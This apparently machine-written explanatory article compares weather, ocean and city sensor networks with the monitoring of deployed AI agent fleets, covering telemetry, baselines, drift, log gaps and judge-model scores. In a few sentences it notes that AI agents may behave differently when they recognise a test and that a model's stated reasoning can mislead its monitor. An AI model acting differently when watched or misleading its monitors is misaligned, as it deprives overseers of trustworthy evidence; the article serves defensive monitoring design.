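# City and planetary sensor networks as a model for detecting anomalous behaviour in deployed AI fleets

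## Sensor networks, AI fleets and the monitoring loop

A sensor network is a set of measuring devices, spread over a city, a country or the planet, that send their readings to a common system. Weather services use these networks to make forecasts, cities use them to track air quality and noise, and earthquake warning systems use them to send alerts before the strongest shaking arrives. The devices vary in quality, some are broken at any given time, and nobody can look at every reading. So operators need a procedure that picks out the readings that reflect a real change and sends them to someone who can respond.

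Companies that run many AI agents have a similar job. An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act, for example by searching a database or sending a message. An AI fleet is many AI agents or model instances in use at once, often sharing models, prompts, tools or servers. In both settings, a node is one reporting unit, such as a seismometer, a phone, an ocean float or one running agent. Telemetry is the records a node sends for monitoring, and a monitor is the program, model or person that reads telemetry and judges whether it is abnormal. It is still unclear how much of what sensor operators have worked out applies when the telemetry consists of texts and actions instead of temperatures and pressures.

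### Two networks and a fleet

The Seoul Metropolitan Government runs one of the larger city platforms, Smart Seoul Data of Things (S-DoT). It installed 850 sensor boxes in 2019 and 250 more in 2020. *Quality Management System for an IoT Meteorological Sensor Network* (Park and Baek, 2023) reports that most hang three to four metres up on streetlight and camera poles, and that the basic model measures temperature, humidity, noise, light, ultraviolet, vibration and dust. Each box sends readings every two minutes, which gives 720 a day for each quantity measured, or roughly 790,000 across the city.

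City officials use the data for policy on air quality, noise and smells, but dust alerts still depend on 25 precision stations. On 7 October 2023, a fireworks festival sent a plume of fine dust westward. *Application of Stationary IoT Sensor Networks to Reduce Exposure to Particulate Matter* (Bang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that the boxes recorded up to 180 micrograms per cubic metre, against a monthly average of 16, and that many places stayed above the alert level of 75 for about an hour. The city issued no alert because the official rule requires two consecutive hours above that level across the precision stations. Bang and colleagues propose a rule that would link the boxes' readings to a response, but they built it around that one evening and call it a proof of concept.

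The planetary example is the WMO Integrated Global Observing System, in which the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) brings together weather stations, balloons, aircraft and other instruments. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) receives 800 million observations a day from all sources and has about 60 million quality-controlled ones available for its models, according to the AlphaGalileo press release *World Meteorological Day Monday 23rd March 2026* (2026). National weather services turn the resulting forecasts into warnings, and civil protection agencies, airlines, farmers and energy companies act on them. A second, less visible group monitors the stations themselves and gets faulty ones repaired. This work is the closer parallel to monitoring an AI fleet, because the fleet's operator also wants to know about the nodes.

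*Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments* (Lorica, 2026) reports that DBS Bank uses chains of 70 to 80 specialised agents to help prepare credit memos, with people responsible for the final analysis. It also warns that most published results of this sort come from vendors or from the companies themselves. If a bank ran 50 such chains at once, it would have 3,500 to 4,000 running agents but only 70 to 80 distinct roles, and the 50 agents in each role would share a prompt. A group of agents that share a component is a segment. Other systems are organised more loosely. In *Crazy Agent Scale*, Wroblewski (2026) reports that the developer Clement Pang, speaking at a November 2026 event, described organising agents like the staff of a company. A waiting agent in Pang's system can write a small program that wakes it when a signal arrives, so the nodes write some of the monitoring code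 themselves.

### The monitoring loop

Both sides can be described with the same loop:

1. A node reports.
2. A monitor checks whether the reading is usable at all.
3. The monitor compares the reading with a baseline, which is the reading to expect if nothing had changed. The difference is the departure.
4. The system combines departures from several nodes.
5. If the combined evidence crosses a threshold, the system raises an alert.
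6. Someone or something acts.
7. The action changes later readings, and the loop runs again.

The WMO's system for land stations goes through all seven steps. A station reports pressure, temperature, humidity and wind. Four forecasting centres, in Europe, Germany, the United States and Japan, check the readings as they feed them into their models and, as a by-product, calculate what ECMWF calls "observation minus background". The background is the model's short-range forecast for that place and time. If a station reports 14.0 °C and the background is 11.5 °C, observation minus background is 2.5 °C.

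A departure doesn't show which of the two numbers is wrong. The main reason to have four centres is to help locate the error. A departure in all four models suggests a problem at the station, while a departure in only one suggests a problem at that centre. In October 2018, many stations in Iceland and Spain appeared in the other centres' reports but were missing from the American one. The stations were working, but they had moved to a new data format that the American system did not yet accept.

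The centres send their results every six hours to a shared web tool, where a regional office reviews them daily. Under WMO's *Introduction to the Incident Management Process*, the office opens a ticket for a suspect station and watches it for five working days, since many problems resolve themselves. If the problem persists, the office raises an incident and notifies the responsible country, whose contact person looks for the cause, proposes a repair and sends weekly updates. The case stays open until later readings show that the station is performing correctly again. Cases that never reach that point go into a log of known problems. The WMO expects that log to include many "silent stations", which its database lists as operational but which send nothing.

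The WMO deliberately accepts a detection delay (the time between a change and the alert that reports it) of five working days to reduce false alarms. That is reasonable for a thermometer but far too long for an agent that can issue refunds.

For AI agents, *Agent System Operations* (2026) describes a sequence much like the middle of the loop: collect monitoring data, detect the anomaly, find its root cause and resolve it. Detection there means identifying which agent went wrong and at which step. Combining data from several nodes is harder, as a hypothetical example in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) shows. A company has separate monitors for its general support agents and its account management agents. In the first week, the support agents resolve 84% of cases themselves and pass 13% to technical staff and 3% to billing. The account agents resolve 69%, send 24% to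 a manager and route 7% back to general support. Both sets of figures match their baselines, so both monitors report normal operations. Neither monitor could detect, for example, whether the same customers were going back and forth between the two groups.

The last step of the loop, repair, also works differently in AI fleets. Repairing a thermometer does not change the weather, so the old baseline still applies. Repairing an agent usually means changing its prompt or its model, which changes the behaviour that the baseline described.

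### Three kinds of anomaly

The simplest anomaly is **a single odd reading**. On 8 January 2021, the coldest day of that year in Seoul, the highest temperatures at the S-DoT boxes averaged −8.4 °C. The box at Changsin reported 5.8 °C. A stovepipe was letting out hot air a metre away on the same wall, so the thermometer was probably working and simply wasn't measuring the weather. Nor was the value impossible: Park and Baek set their physical limits for air temperature at −40 and 80 °C. It was odd only beside the other boxes, and for that they use the statistic

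$$T = \frac{x - M}{q_{75} - q_{25}}$$

where $x$ is the reading, $M$ is the median of all readings at that moment, and the denominator is the spread of the middle half. A reading becomes unreliable when $T$ is above 2 or below −2. If the average stands in for the median, Changsin was 14.2 degrees out, and the test would flag it unless the middle half of the city's boxes spanned more than 7.1 degrees. In practice Park and Baek removed all 25 wall-mounted boxes before running any test.

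An equivalent in an AI fleet would be an agent that normally looks up a customer's record once per case but on one occasion looks it up 400 times. Most unusual behaviour will be less clear-cut, because a language model can answer the same prompt in different ways even when nothing is wrong.

**Drift** is slow change in a node, its monitor or its operating conditions. A thermometer that reads a tenth of a degree higher each month never makes a suspicious jump, but after a year it is off by 1.2 degrees. InfoQ's *AI in Production* (2026), a report on a webinar, names semantic drift and embedding drift as sources of significant errors in agents. Semantic drift is a gradual change in what a term or data field means in practice. Embeddings are lists of numbers that software uses to find texts with similar meanings. When they shift, an agent's searches can return worse material without any error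 message.

**A regime shift** is a lasting move of a whole system from one pattern of behaviour to another, as when a clear lake turns murky and stays murky. Global warming is a looser example, because it is lasting and worldwide but gradual. Xinhua's *Today is World Meteorological Day* (2026) relays the WMO's finding that 2015 to 2025 were the eleven hottest years on record, with 2025 about 1.43 °C above the average for 1850 to 1900. Warming still creates the same practical problem as a sudden shift, since every year would now look abnormal against a baseline from the old period. An AI fleet can shift abruptly. When a vendor replaces the model behind several thousand agents, all of them can start writing differently and choosing different tools that same afternoon. Comparing agents with their neighbours would not reveal the shift, because they have all changed together. Someone must then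 decide whether the new behaviour is a fault or the new normal.

### How far AI monitoring has come

The broadest survey of the AI side comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which published it in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4. To write it, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, drew on three workshops held in April and May 2025, with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. They also reviewed literature, starting from 23 papers and following citations until they had 87. Two reviewers then sorted the workshop quotations by theme, and the team sorted excerpts from the papers in the same way. This gave six categories of monitoring:

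| Category | What the operator wants to know |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended |
| Operational | Whether the infrastructure delivers consistent service |
| Human factors | Whether outputs are of high quality and the system is transparent to people |
| Security | Where the system is open to attack and misuse |
| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws, standards and guidelines |
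| Large-scale impacts | Whether the wider effects are good for people |

The WMO judges its stations on availability, timeliness and accuracy. Those measures correspond roughly to the first two rows, and no station check corresponds to the other four. Even in the first two rows, station monitoring is much more mature than AI monitoring. The WMO's prototype web tool colours a station green if it delivers at least 80% of the expected observations, orange between 30 and 80%, and red below 30%. The NIST workshop participants were still asking whether anyone had established performance baselines, and said that operators needed thresholds for deviation from them. One said it was unclear what the plan is once a monitor detects an anomaly. The participants therefore had trouble with the baseline, alert and response stages of the loop.

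Rao and colleagues conclude that best practices, validated methods and common terminology are all "nascent". The evidence is expert opinion taken from notes, so it can't show how common any of these problems is. The workshops also took place in spring 2025, before much of the recent growth in agents. But the conclusion matches what the participants said. The report also includes a remark, directly relevant to the comparison with sensor networks, that useful research on monitoring may already exist outside AI and that people in the field may be overlooking it because its authors framed it differently.

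### Earlier comparisons and a test for transfer

No preprint seems to propose or test city or planetary sensor networks as a model for monitoring AI fleets, although such a proposal may exist elsewhere. Writers have borrowed from other fields instead. Chace (2026), in *We're flying blind on agents*, compares company agents to a growing fleet of black boxes with no air-traffic control. Tsoukatos, Jananthan and Kepner (2026), in *Agentic Network Traffic Monitoring*, treat agents as computers on a network and record their traffic in large matrices, so far with simulated agents. *Toward AI epidemiology* (2025) comes closest. It proposes that an institution track how often its experts override the AI's recommendations for each type of task, with a high rate for one type prompting a review. This approach monitors at the population level against a human baseline, but an expert must look at each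 case.

Other papers come close to the institutional side of the WMO's arrangement. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) proposes a federated international body that would use open-source intelligence to look for AI systems operating outside human control. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) argues for monitoring networks of agents as a whole, as well as the individual systems in them. Sensor networks are also starting to use AI themselves. *Physics-Aware Machine Learning for Seismic and Volcanic Signal Interpretation* (2026) recommends that observatories check their own machine-learning models for drift, so some sensor networks already have a small AI monitoring problem.

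**A part of the sensor-network design transfers to AI fleets if the conditions that make it work also hold there.** A likeness between the two diagrams isn't enough. For example, ECMWF credits redundancy across different kinds of instrument with softening the effect of data outages. This works because a satellite, a balloon and a ground station tend to fail for different reasons. A thousand agents running on one model version don't meet that condition, because a flaw in the model can affect them all on the same day.

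Thermometers also meet some conditions too obvious to state. A thermometer gives the same reading whether or not anyone is checking it, but an AI system might behave differently under monitoring, which is one of the barriers Rao and colleagues list. Weather services can exchange temperatures without exposing anyone, but sharing agent logs full of customers' messages could expose those customers. Critics of city sensing raise the same concern about some of what streetlights can record. An operator can sometimes make up for a condition that isn't met. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* suggests diversifying the models that agents run on, which would restore some of the independence that weather networks get from using different instruments. Whether that is worth doing depends on what a second model costs and how much its failures differ from those of the first.

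## What each node reports and how far the reading can be trusted

An operator can compare one reading with another only if each comes with its unit, its location, and the identity and calibration history of the device that produced it. A reading of 35.02, for example, might be a salinity in practical salinity units (close to grams of salt per kilogram of seawater), taken at a known depth and position in the Atlantic by a sensor with a known serial number and calibration date. The operator needs the serial number to look up the device's earlier readings or find other devices from the same factory batch.

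Argo, the international programme of ocean floats, keeps all four. An Argo float drifts at depth, rises about every ten days while measuring temperature, salinity and pressure, and sends the profile by satellite. *Argo salinity* (Wong, Gilson and Cabanes, 2023) puts the total at more than two million profiles in 20 years. The WMO gives each float a unique number for life. *Salinity Drift Adjustment Example*, from the US ocean laboratory PMEL, still uses float 3900059 to show how to correct for sensor drift, although that float entered the Pacific in late 2001 and sent only 37 profiles.

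Argo's files store every raw value a float sends alongside a corrected value, which has a quality flag and, after expert review, an estimated error. The raw value stays unchanged, so analysts can later check or redo the correction.

Some Argo floats discarded raw readings that were needed to correct their data. A float's pressure sensor should read zero at the surface, so any other value there reveals drift. Older controller boards on a float model called APEX changed every negative surface value to zero before transmission. A sensor that had drifted downwards therefore appeared not to have drifted, and Argo lists the affected profiles as impossible to correct. Until Argo dealt with them, pressure errors on APEX floats made the upper ocean appear to have warmed less between 2003 and 2008 than it had.

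### Calibration beside a reference instrument

PurpleAir sells inexpensive outdoor air sensors. Each one shines a laser through a sample of air and estimates the mass of fine particles (PM2.5, those under 2.5 micrometres across) from the light they reflect. But the reflected light doesn't depend only on mass. Particles swell in damp air, for instance, which makes the sensor overestimate their mass. To correct for this, researchers place the sensor within a few metres of an instrument that meets regulatory standards, record both for days or weeks, and fit a formula that converts the sensor's readings into the instrument's.

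The best-known formula comes from Karoline Barkjohn and colleagues at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), who published it in 2021:

$$\text{PM}_{2.5} = 0.524\,P - 0.0862\,H + 5.75$$

Here $P$ is the average of the sensor's two laser channels in micrograms per cubic metre, and $H$ is the relative humidity in percent. If the sensor reads 40 at 50% humidity, the corrected value is 20.96 − 4.31 + 5.75, or 22.4. At 80% humidity the same raw reading becomes 19.8. In perfectly clean air the formula gives a negative concentration once humidity passes about 67%, so a monitor that rejects impossible values could reject some that the correction created.

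The formula also has an upper limit. *The Relationship between Indoor and Outdoor Fine Particulate Matter*, a study of a Chicago high-rise, applies it only below a raw reading of 343. Barkjohn, Holder and colleagues (2022), in *Correction and Accuracy of PurpleAir PM2.5 Measurements for Extreme Wildfire Smoke*, report that above about 300 the sensors may stop responding in proportion to the smoke. This is a problem for a warning network because people most want the reading when the smoke is thickest. Disagreement between PurpleAir and the official monitors had already confused the public during smoke episodes.

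*Characterizing Particulate Matter Impacts of Smoke From 2022 to 2023 Agricultural Burning* describes a 14-day test of the correction in Fort Collins, Colorado, with the sensors less than five metres from a reference monitor. The correction reduced the average gap between sensor and monitor by 44%, from 3.62 to 2.03 micrograms per cubic metre, but the correlation between them also fell, from 0.85 to 0.64. Multiplying readings by a constant or adding one can't change a correlation, so the humidity term is the likely cause. Because the corrected readings followed changes in the true level less closely, someone looking for sudden changes at that site might have done better with the raw readings.

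Agreement between the two lasers in a sensor is weak evidence that its reading is accurate, because both lasers sample the same air and share the same humidity error. In the same test, the two laser channels in each sensor differed by only 0.59 on average after correction, while the sensor as a whole was still 2.03 away from the reference.

A sensor's age also affects how far its readings can be trusted, and judging sensors only by the size of their error can favour the worse ones. *Validation of PurpleAir PM2.5 Sensors in Temperate Urban Environments* compared 21 sensors with a reference sampler on a university roof in Pennsylvania in 2024 and 2025, and found the EPA's formula the most accurate of the corrections it tried. Before correction, one channel of the older sensors had a typical error of 4.3 micrograms, against 5.8 for the new sensors, but its readings accounted for only 32% of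 the variation in the reference measurements, against 77% for the new ones.

Calibrations also change. *Calibration of PurpleAir PA-I and PA-II Monitors Using Daily Mean PM2.5 Concentrations* compared 182 PurpleAir monitors with 47 regulatory ones in three western states over 4.7 years, and raised the conversion factor in a different correction method from 3 to 3.4. Anyone who adopted the new factor without recalculating the older data would see an apparent jump in pollution of about 12% on the day of the switch. Recalculating is easy because the raw data still exist.

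### The salinity fault that looked like ocean change

Argo floats rarely come back, so the programme cannot put them beside a reference instrument every few months and has to judge their sensors remotely.

Argo floats calculate salinity from how well seawater conducts electricity, with a target accuracy of 0.01 units. From 2015, an unusual number of them began to report saltier and saltier water. Sea-Bird Scientific made the sensors, and its research director suspected a known fault in the urethane that seals the sensor's wiring (Murphy, 2018, *Response to observed salinity drift in Argo float fleet*). Seawater could seep between the urethane and the glass cell and give the current a second path, which would make the water in the cell seem more conductive and therefore saltier.

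Sea-Bird had found the urethane problem in the summer of 2014 and had screened new cells for it. Staff put the cells through repeated pressure cycles in seawater for up to 30 days and removed any that leaked current. The remaining cells then stayed stable through months of calibration. Murphy said this made the company confident that no vulnerable cells had reached the fleet. He added that other Sea-Bird products returning for calibration had shown no such drift. But many of the bad float sensors drifted only in their second year at sea, too late for a 30-day test to detect.

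**Argo's expert review** caught sensor drift that the factory had missed. For each float, software uses nearby measurements from research ships and from floats that have already passed review to estimate the salinity the float should have measured along its route. It compares the estimate with the float's readings at the ten temperature levels where salinity varied least, so that ordinary variation in the ocean doesn't hide the drift. Then it fits a smooth line to the differences over many profiles. A steadily growing difference suggests that the sensor is drifting, but an oceanographer still has to decide, because the float may have moved into different water. The results usually appear 12 to 18 months after the measurement.

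In February 2018, the oceanographer Susan Wijffels analysed floats whose readings had drifted upwards early in their lives. Their sensors appeared to date from the second half of 2014. That September, Argo (2018) warned its users about serial numbers 6000 to 7100 and estimated that about 25% of incoming real-time profiles might be biased. The data centres began adding the suspect floats to a "grey list", which automatically gives their new readings a lower quality flag.

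The first description of the faulty group was too narrow, because the fault continued in later batches. Argo now lists three ranges of serial numbers, the last running from 10000 to 11100. Sea-Bird changed its manufacturing at the end of 2018 and issued a recall in 2021. In some batches, more than half of the sensors had drifted by the end of their second year, according to Argo (2021).

For the programme as a whole, Argo counts affected profiles, not floats. Wong and colleagues give this breakdown as of April 2022:

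| Result of expert review | Share of all profiles |
|---|---|
| Good, no correction needed | about 54% |
| Drifted salty, corrected | about 10% |
| Drifted fresh, corrected | about 4% |
| Bad and beyond correction | about 12% |
| Still waiting for review | about 20% |

Reviewers had therefore corrected or rejected about a third of the profiles they had examined. Correctable salty drift peaked at 17% of each year's profiles in 2017 and 2018. This is lower than the 25% in the 2018 warning partly because the warning covered every recent profile that might be biased, while the 17% includes only profiles that reviewers found to be both biased and correctable.

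Many researchers used the data before the reviewers had finished. Ponte, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *How salty is the global ocean*, checked the floats against satellite measurements of the ocean's gravity. The amount of salt in the ocean hardly changes, so its average salinity depends mainly on how much fresh water it holds. Satellites can estimate that from gravity, with a separate allowance for melting sea ice, which freshens the ocean without adding to its mass. By this measure, most salinity estimates based on floats and similar instruments had been badly biased since about 2015. Wong and colleagues recount that four of the five data products in the comparison showed a false rise, and that the exception had applied stricter quality control. Eos' *Are Rogue Argo Floats Skewing Ocean Salinity Data Products* reports that disagreement among such products tripled over 2015–2019.

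The oceanographer Xinfeng Liang warns in the University of Delaware's *UD's Xinfeng Liang publishes a paper* that if you analyse the drifting data, "you might get some exciting results". A false rise in salinity looks like a discovery about the global water cycle.

Comparisons with readings from ships and trusted neighbouring floats showed that the sensors were wrong. The serial numbers then showed which other floats to suspect, including many whose sensors had not yet drifted far enough for anyone to notice. In an AI fleet, a range of serial numbers would be called a segment. Argo could find the affected range only because it had recorded which sensor was in which float.

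### What a running agent reports

An AI agent's main telemetry is its log, which is mostly text. AAIF's *Agent observability what to track first* recommends a "trace" that records every model call and tool call, arranged as a tree with the whole run at its root. If one agent starts another, the second agent's record becomes a branch of the first agent's. Users or another model may also rate the result.

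Some of this telemetry has units. Operators can count tool calls, time them in seconds, and measure cost in dollars. Tokens, the chunks of text that a model processes, are a less consistent unit because different models can divide the same sentence into different numbers of them. Token counts can therefore jump when an operator switches models, even if the agents write exactly the same text.

An agent's task and place in the workflow are the closest equivalent to a sensor's location. Forty searches may be normal for an agent preparing a market report but far too many for one checking a delivery date.

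It is less clear what a single reading should be. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) points out that one call to a model is too small a unit and that a full run takes a lot of resources to examine. The ideal reading would be the spread of results over many runs of the same task, but a deployed agent normally does each task once. Failures can also appear many steps after their cause. In the paper's example, an agent reads an outdated memory record at step 3 and fails at step 18. A monitor that scores each step separately would attribute the failure to the wrong step.

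Standard software monitoring can also miss faults in an agent. It treats a web service as healthy when the service returns 200, the code for a normal response, but an agent can return 200 with a completely wrong answer. If the operator stores only the code, the record lacks the values that would have revealed the fault, as happened with the APEX pressure data. *A Survey on AgentOps* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) likewise warns that a successfully completed run may still contain an anomaly, such as an invented fact.

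User ratings avoid some of these problems because a person has judged the result, but the people who rate aren't a random sample. Suppose an agent handles 10,000 cases and satisfies 90% of the customers. If 2% of the satisfied customers and 6% of the unsatisfied ones leave a rating, the company receives 180 positive ratings and 60 negative, or 75% positive. If a redesigned page then makes it easier to complain, and 8% of the unsatisfied customers leave a rating, the positive share falls to 69% although the agent hasn't changed. Customers may also be satisfied with bad work, for example when they receive a refund they weren't entitled to.

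### Scores from another model

Reading thousands of logs by hand takes too long, so operators often use a second model to score them, perhaps from 1 to 10 for helpfulness. The score looks like a sensor reading because it is a number that operators can average and plot on a dashboard.

But the score has no fixed unit. Laboratories define a microgram independently of any air sensor, so it is the same in Seoul and Pennsylvania, whereas a helpfulness score of 7 has no definition outside the scoring model and its instructions. The step from 6 to 7 may not equal the step from 8 to 9, and another model could give the same conversation a 5 without either model being faulty. The scale can also change when a vendor updates the scoring model or an engineer rewrites its instructions.

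An operator can measure that movement by scoring the same conversations twice. Call the old scoring model $J_1$ and the new one $J_2$, and let $A$ and $B$ be the conversations from before and after the switch. The change on the dashboard then splits into two parts:

$$J_2(B) - J_1(A) = \underbrace{[J_1(B) - J_1(A)]}_{\text{change in the agents}} + \underbrace{[J_2(B) - J_1(B)]}_{\text{change in the scale}}$$

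Suppose the average score falls from 7.8 to 7.2 in the week the scoring model is updated. The operator runs the old scoring model on the new conversations and gets 7.6. The agents then account for 0.2 of the drop and the new scoring model for 0.4. This split assumes that the old model scores both weeks by the same standard. It also requires the operator to have kept the conversations and to still be able to run the old model, which a vendor may have withdrawn. If the old model is unavailable, the operator can at least keep a set of conversations with their old scores and send it to every new scoring model. This resembles a fixed probe (an unchanging set of test inputs sent repeatedly to a deployed model), but it tests the scoring model instead of the deployed one.

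Subtracting 0.4 from every score is unlikely to be enough, for the same reason that the PurpleAir formula needs a humidity term: the error can vary with conditions. A new scoring model might score long answers lower than the old one did and short answers the same. The operator would then have to fit a separate correction for each kind of conversation, and check the corrections again whenever the mix of conversations changed.

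None of this shows whether either scoring model is right. To find out, the operator needs a reference like Argo's ship measurements. Human experts can score a sample, but they disagree with one another and their standards change over time. Checkable outcomes, such as whether a refund reached the customer's account or a program passed its tests, are a firmer reference where they exist. But they cover only part of what a helpfulness score is meant to measure, so the reference for the rest is weak at best.

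A fault can also affect more of an AI fleet at once than it did in Argo. Argo's fault spread through some of the sensors over a few years, which left healthy floats for comparison. If a company uses one scoring model for its whole fleet, a single update can shift every agent's score on the same day. Comparing the agents with one another won't reveal this shared fault, meaning one cause that makes several apparently separate nodes or monitors wrong together.

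### What the logs leave out

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes Google's approach to logging, which records an agent's inputs, tool calls, parameters, outputs and, where feasible, intermediate reasoning. A company that runs an open model on its own machines can also record the model's internal state, which *Agent System Operations* describes as finer evidence of faults that begin inside the model.

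*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, November 2026), a survey of 90 studies, gives the most systematic account of the gaps in agent logs. It compares logging methods by ten criteria, covering where they record, what they record and how. Most methods capture individual model and tool calls well, but they are much less consistent in recording interactions between agents, the reasoning behind an action and the permissions under which an agent acted. A log can therefore record everything two agents did without showing that one was acting on the other's instructions.

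The survey covers published research, so it can't show how often companies have these gaps in practice. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026) lists eight gaps in what developers can observe on one working platform, Agentverse. The platform keeps only a rolling window of recent log entries, with no searchable history, and sends no alerts about unexpected behaviour. Alerts would be hard to add, because without a history there can be no baseline.

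Agent logs also lack a common format. OpenTelemetry's *AI Agent Observability*, from a project that writes open standards for software telemetry, notes that different frameworks (the software kits developers use to build agents) record activity differently. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) compares current practice to keeping customers' addresses in free-text notes rather than in separate columns for street and city. Each note is readable, but counting the customers in each city is hard. Some tools now convert logs into a shared format, although Wang, Sun and colleagues warn that identical structure doesn't guarantee identical meaning. If one agent writes "completed" when a tool responds and another writes it only when the customer's problem is solved, putting both entries in the same column treats two different measurements as one.

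**The identity of the agent** may be the most serious gap. Le Fil IA's *Il faut d'urgence surveiller en temps réel les actions des agents d'IA* (2026) reports that researchers from universities, civil society and industry examined the four most widely used agent frameworks and found no persistent agent identifiers and no record of which person had approved which task. The article is a French summary of an opinion piece published in MIT Technology Review in October 2026. AI agents wrote it, and the site published it without human review. The finding is therefore third-hand, and because the summary names neither the study nor the four frameworks, readers can't judge the study's methods from it.

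*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), which compares what popular frameworks supply without extra software, partly supports this. It reports gaps in four frameworks, but they are not all the same. CrewAI lacks identity, while OpenAI's Agents SDK and Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK lack a lineage record, meaning a record of where an action or a piece of data came from. AutoGen's gap is in connecting traces across free-form group chats. A company can also add its own identifiers, so a gap in a framework doesn't prove a gap in every fleet built on it.

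The opinion piece compares the situation to a bank that hires a thousand employees with access to customer accounts and changes their badges every day. Argo's experience suggests that a permanent badge would not be enough. A float keeps the same number for life, but the salinity fault was linked to the serial number of one component inside it. An agent has more components than a float, and its operator can replace them at any time. Its log would need to record the agent's identifier and the versions of the model, system prompt and tools behind each action. Otherwise, nobody can find out what fifty misbehaving agents have in common.

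The log itself also has to be trustworthy. *Auditable Agents* (2026) argues that a dashboard can show prompts and tool names and still fail an audit, because it omits approvals or the identity of whoever made a call, or because nothing prevents later changes. One remedy is a hash chain, in which each entry contains a short code calculated from the entry before it, so altering or removing an old entry breaks the sequence. This protects an entry only after the software has written it, so the chain preserves false entries as well as true ones.

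*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) distinguishes between a trace, which records an event, and evidence, which connects the event to a responsible person and to a procedure for challenging it. A company could store every token its agents produce and still have nobody with the authority to reverse a wrongly refused loan.

Logs are also limited as evidence of how agents will behave in future. *agent-risk* (2026) works out when old logs alone are enough for a company to approve a change to its agents. In its test environment, the logs did not settle either of two decisions about when an agent may retry. Rerunning only the cases that the logs had left open gave the same answers as a live test with half as many agent calls, although the test used small models from a single family.

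### Nodes that react to being measured

Reporting can change even a simple instrument. Early Argo floats spent 6 to 18 hours at the surface sending their data by satellite, and contamination there made their salinity readings too low. In 2001 and 2002, about 28% of profiles needed correcting for this error. A newer satellite system cut the time at the surface to about 30 minutes, and the problem declined.

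People can tamper with sensors. In 2017, a court in the Chinese city of Xi'an convicted environmental officials who had blocked the air intakes of monitoring stations with cotton gauze. The gauze filtered out particles, so the readings fell while the air stayed just as dirty. Calibration might not have caught this, because the instruments were correctly measuring the air that reached them. An untouched station nearby could have shown the difference. Officials responsible for air quality have a reason to want low readings, and the same concern applies to any company that judges a team by scores the team can influence.

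AI nodes may behave differently when they recognise a test, so *agent-risk* limits its conclusions to agents that don't anticipate the change under study. A model's stated reasoning can also mislead its monitor.

Operators therefore need some records that don't depend on the agent's own account. Wang, Sun and colleagues describe methods that record activity from outside, such as at the gateway between an agent and its tools. These records contain less about what the agent was trying to do, and only a few methods combine them with the richer internal logs. But they can be better evidence of what happened. For example, a payment system's record is better evidence that a refund went out than the agent's own statement.

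## How a system decides what a normal reading would have been

A temperature of 14 °C can be normal or alarming, depending on the place, the hour and the weather. Weather services take their baseline from a forecast. Operators of AI fleets have no such forecast, so they use several partial substitutes.

### Observation minus forecast

ECMWF's *IFS Documentation* (2026), which describes the system in use since May 2026, gives the departure as

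$$d = y - H(x)$$

where $y$ is the observation and $x$ is the state of the atmosphere in a short forecast that starts from ECMWF's latest estimate. $H$ is the code that converts this state into a reading. For a thermometer, $H$ mostly interpolates between points on the model's grid. A satellite measures radiation, so $H$ must calculate how much radiation the forecast atmosphere would send up to it.

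Both numbers contain errors. If the errors are unrelated, the departure should have a variance of $\sigma_o^2 + \sigma_b^2$, where $\sigma_o$ is the typical error of the observation and $\sigma_b$ that of the forecast. ECMWF's software compares the actual departure with this expectation:

$$R = \frac{d^2}{\sigma_o^2 + \sigma_b^2}$$

For temperature, a reading with $R$ above 9 gets the flag "probably correct", above 16 "probably incorrect", and above 25 "incorrect". These limits correspond to departures of three, four and five times the expected spread.

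The station reported 14.0 °C when the forecast was 11.5 °C. If the typical errors are 1.2 degrees for the observation and 0.9 for the forecast, the expected variance is 1.44 + 0.81, or 2.25. The squared difference between the report and the forecast is 6.25, so $R$ is 6.25 / 2.25, or 2.8, and the reading passes without a flag. A report of 18 °C would give an $R$ of 18.8 and count as probably incorrect. A report of 20 °C would give 32, and the software would exclude it automatically.

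The limits vary by measurement. For example, they are wider for surface pressure and half as large for winds from buoys. The software also rejects some aircraft reports of exactly zero wind when the forecast wind exceeds 5 metres per second, presumably because a zero often means a missing value.

A thermometer that always reads one degree too warm passes this test, because one degree is far below the first limit of 4.5, but the running mean can detect it. With four readings a day for ten days, the average of the 40 departures has a typical error of about 0.24 degrees, so a lasting shift of one degree is detectable. In practice the average is less precise, because forecast errors often persist from one reading to the next. ECMWF keeps a monthly blocklist of stations whose recent readings were too noisy or biased relative to the forecast, and its software excludes them.

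A separate alarm system tracks the number of observations and the mean and spread of their departures for each satellite channel, region or station. *Automatic checking of observations at ECMWF* (Dahoui, 2014) describes a version that issued a warning when a statistic was more than five standard deviations from its recent mean, and a severe warning at ten. On 19 April 2013, the spread jumped for several channels of one satellite instrument because the Moon had moved into the patch of empty space that the instrument used for calibration.

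*Recent developments in the automatic checking of Earth system observations* (Dahoui, Bormann and colleagues, 2020) describes a later version that calculates normal limits from the past ten days but skips the last two, so that a new fault doesn't immediately affect the limits used to detect it. For satellites, it also has slower-moving limits to detect drift.

### Why the forecast counts as evidence

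Physical laws connect readings from different stations. Pressure differences drive winds, and the air over Ireland in the morning may be over Wales by the evening. A forecast for one station therefore depends mostly on earlier measurements from other instruments, so a broken thermometer has little influence on the forecast used to check it. If the forecast and the reading shared an error, it would cancel out in the departure (the reading minus the forecast), and the bad reading would appear normal.

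The forecast also has to be accurate. If its typical error were 3 degrees instead of 0.9, the station in the example could be 16 degrees off before the software rejected its reading.

Sometimes the forecasting system itself is at fault. After an upgrade in 2010, ECMWF's software intermittently rejected correct surface pressure readings across much of Europe, and this continued throughout 2011. Dahoui traces the problem to a mismatch between two parts of ECMWF's own software.

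ECMWF now uses several clues to tell the two kinds of fault apart. If a satellite's departures are abnormal in every region, the satellite is probably at fault. If they are abnormal in only one region or two neighbouring ones, the cause probably lies elsewhere. The system also checks an ensemble, a set of forecasts that start from slightly different conditions. When these disagree more than usual, the forecast is uncertain, so a large departure is weaker evidence of an instrument fault.

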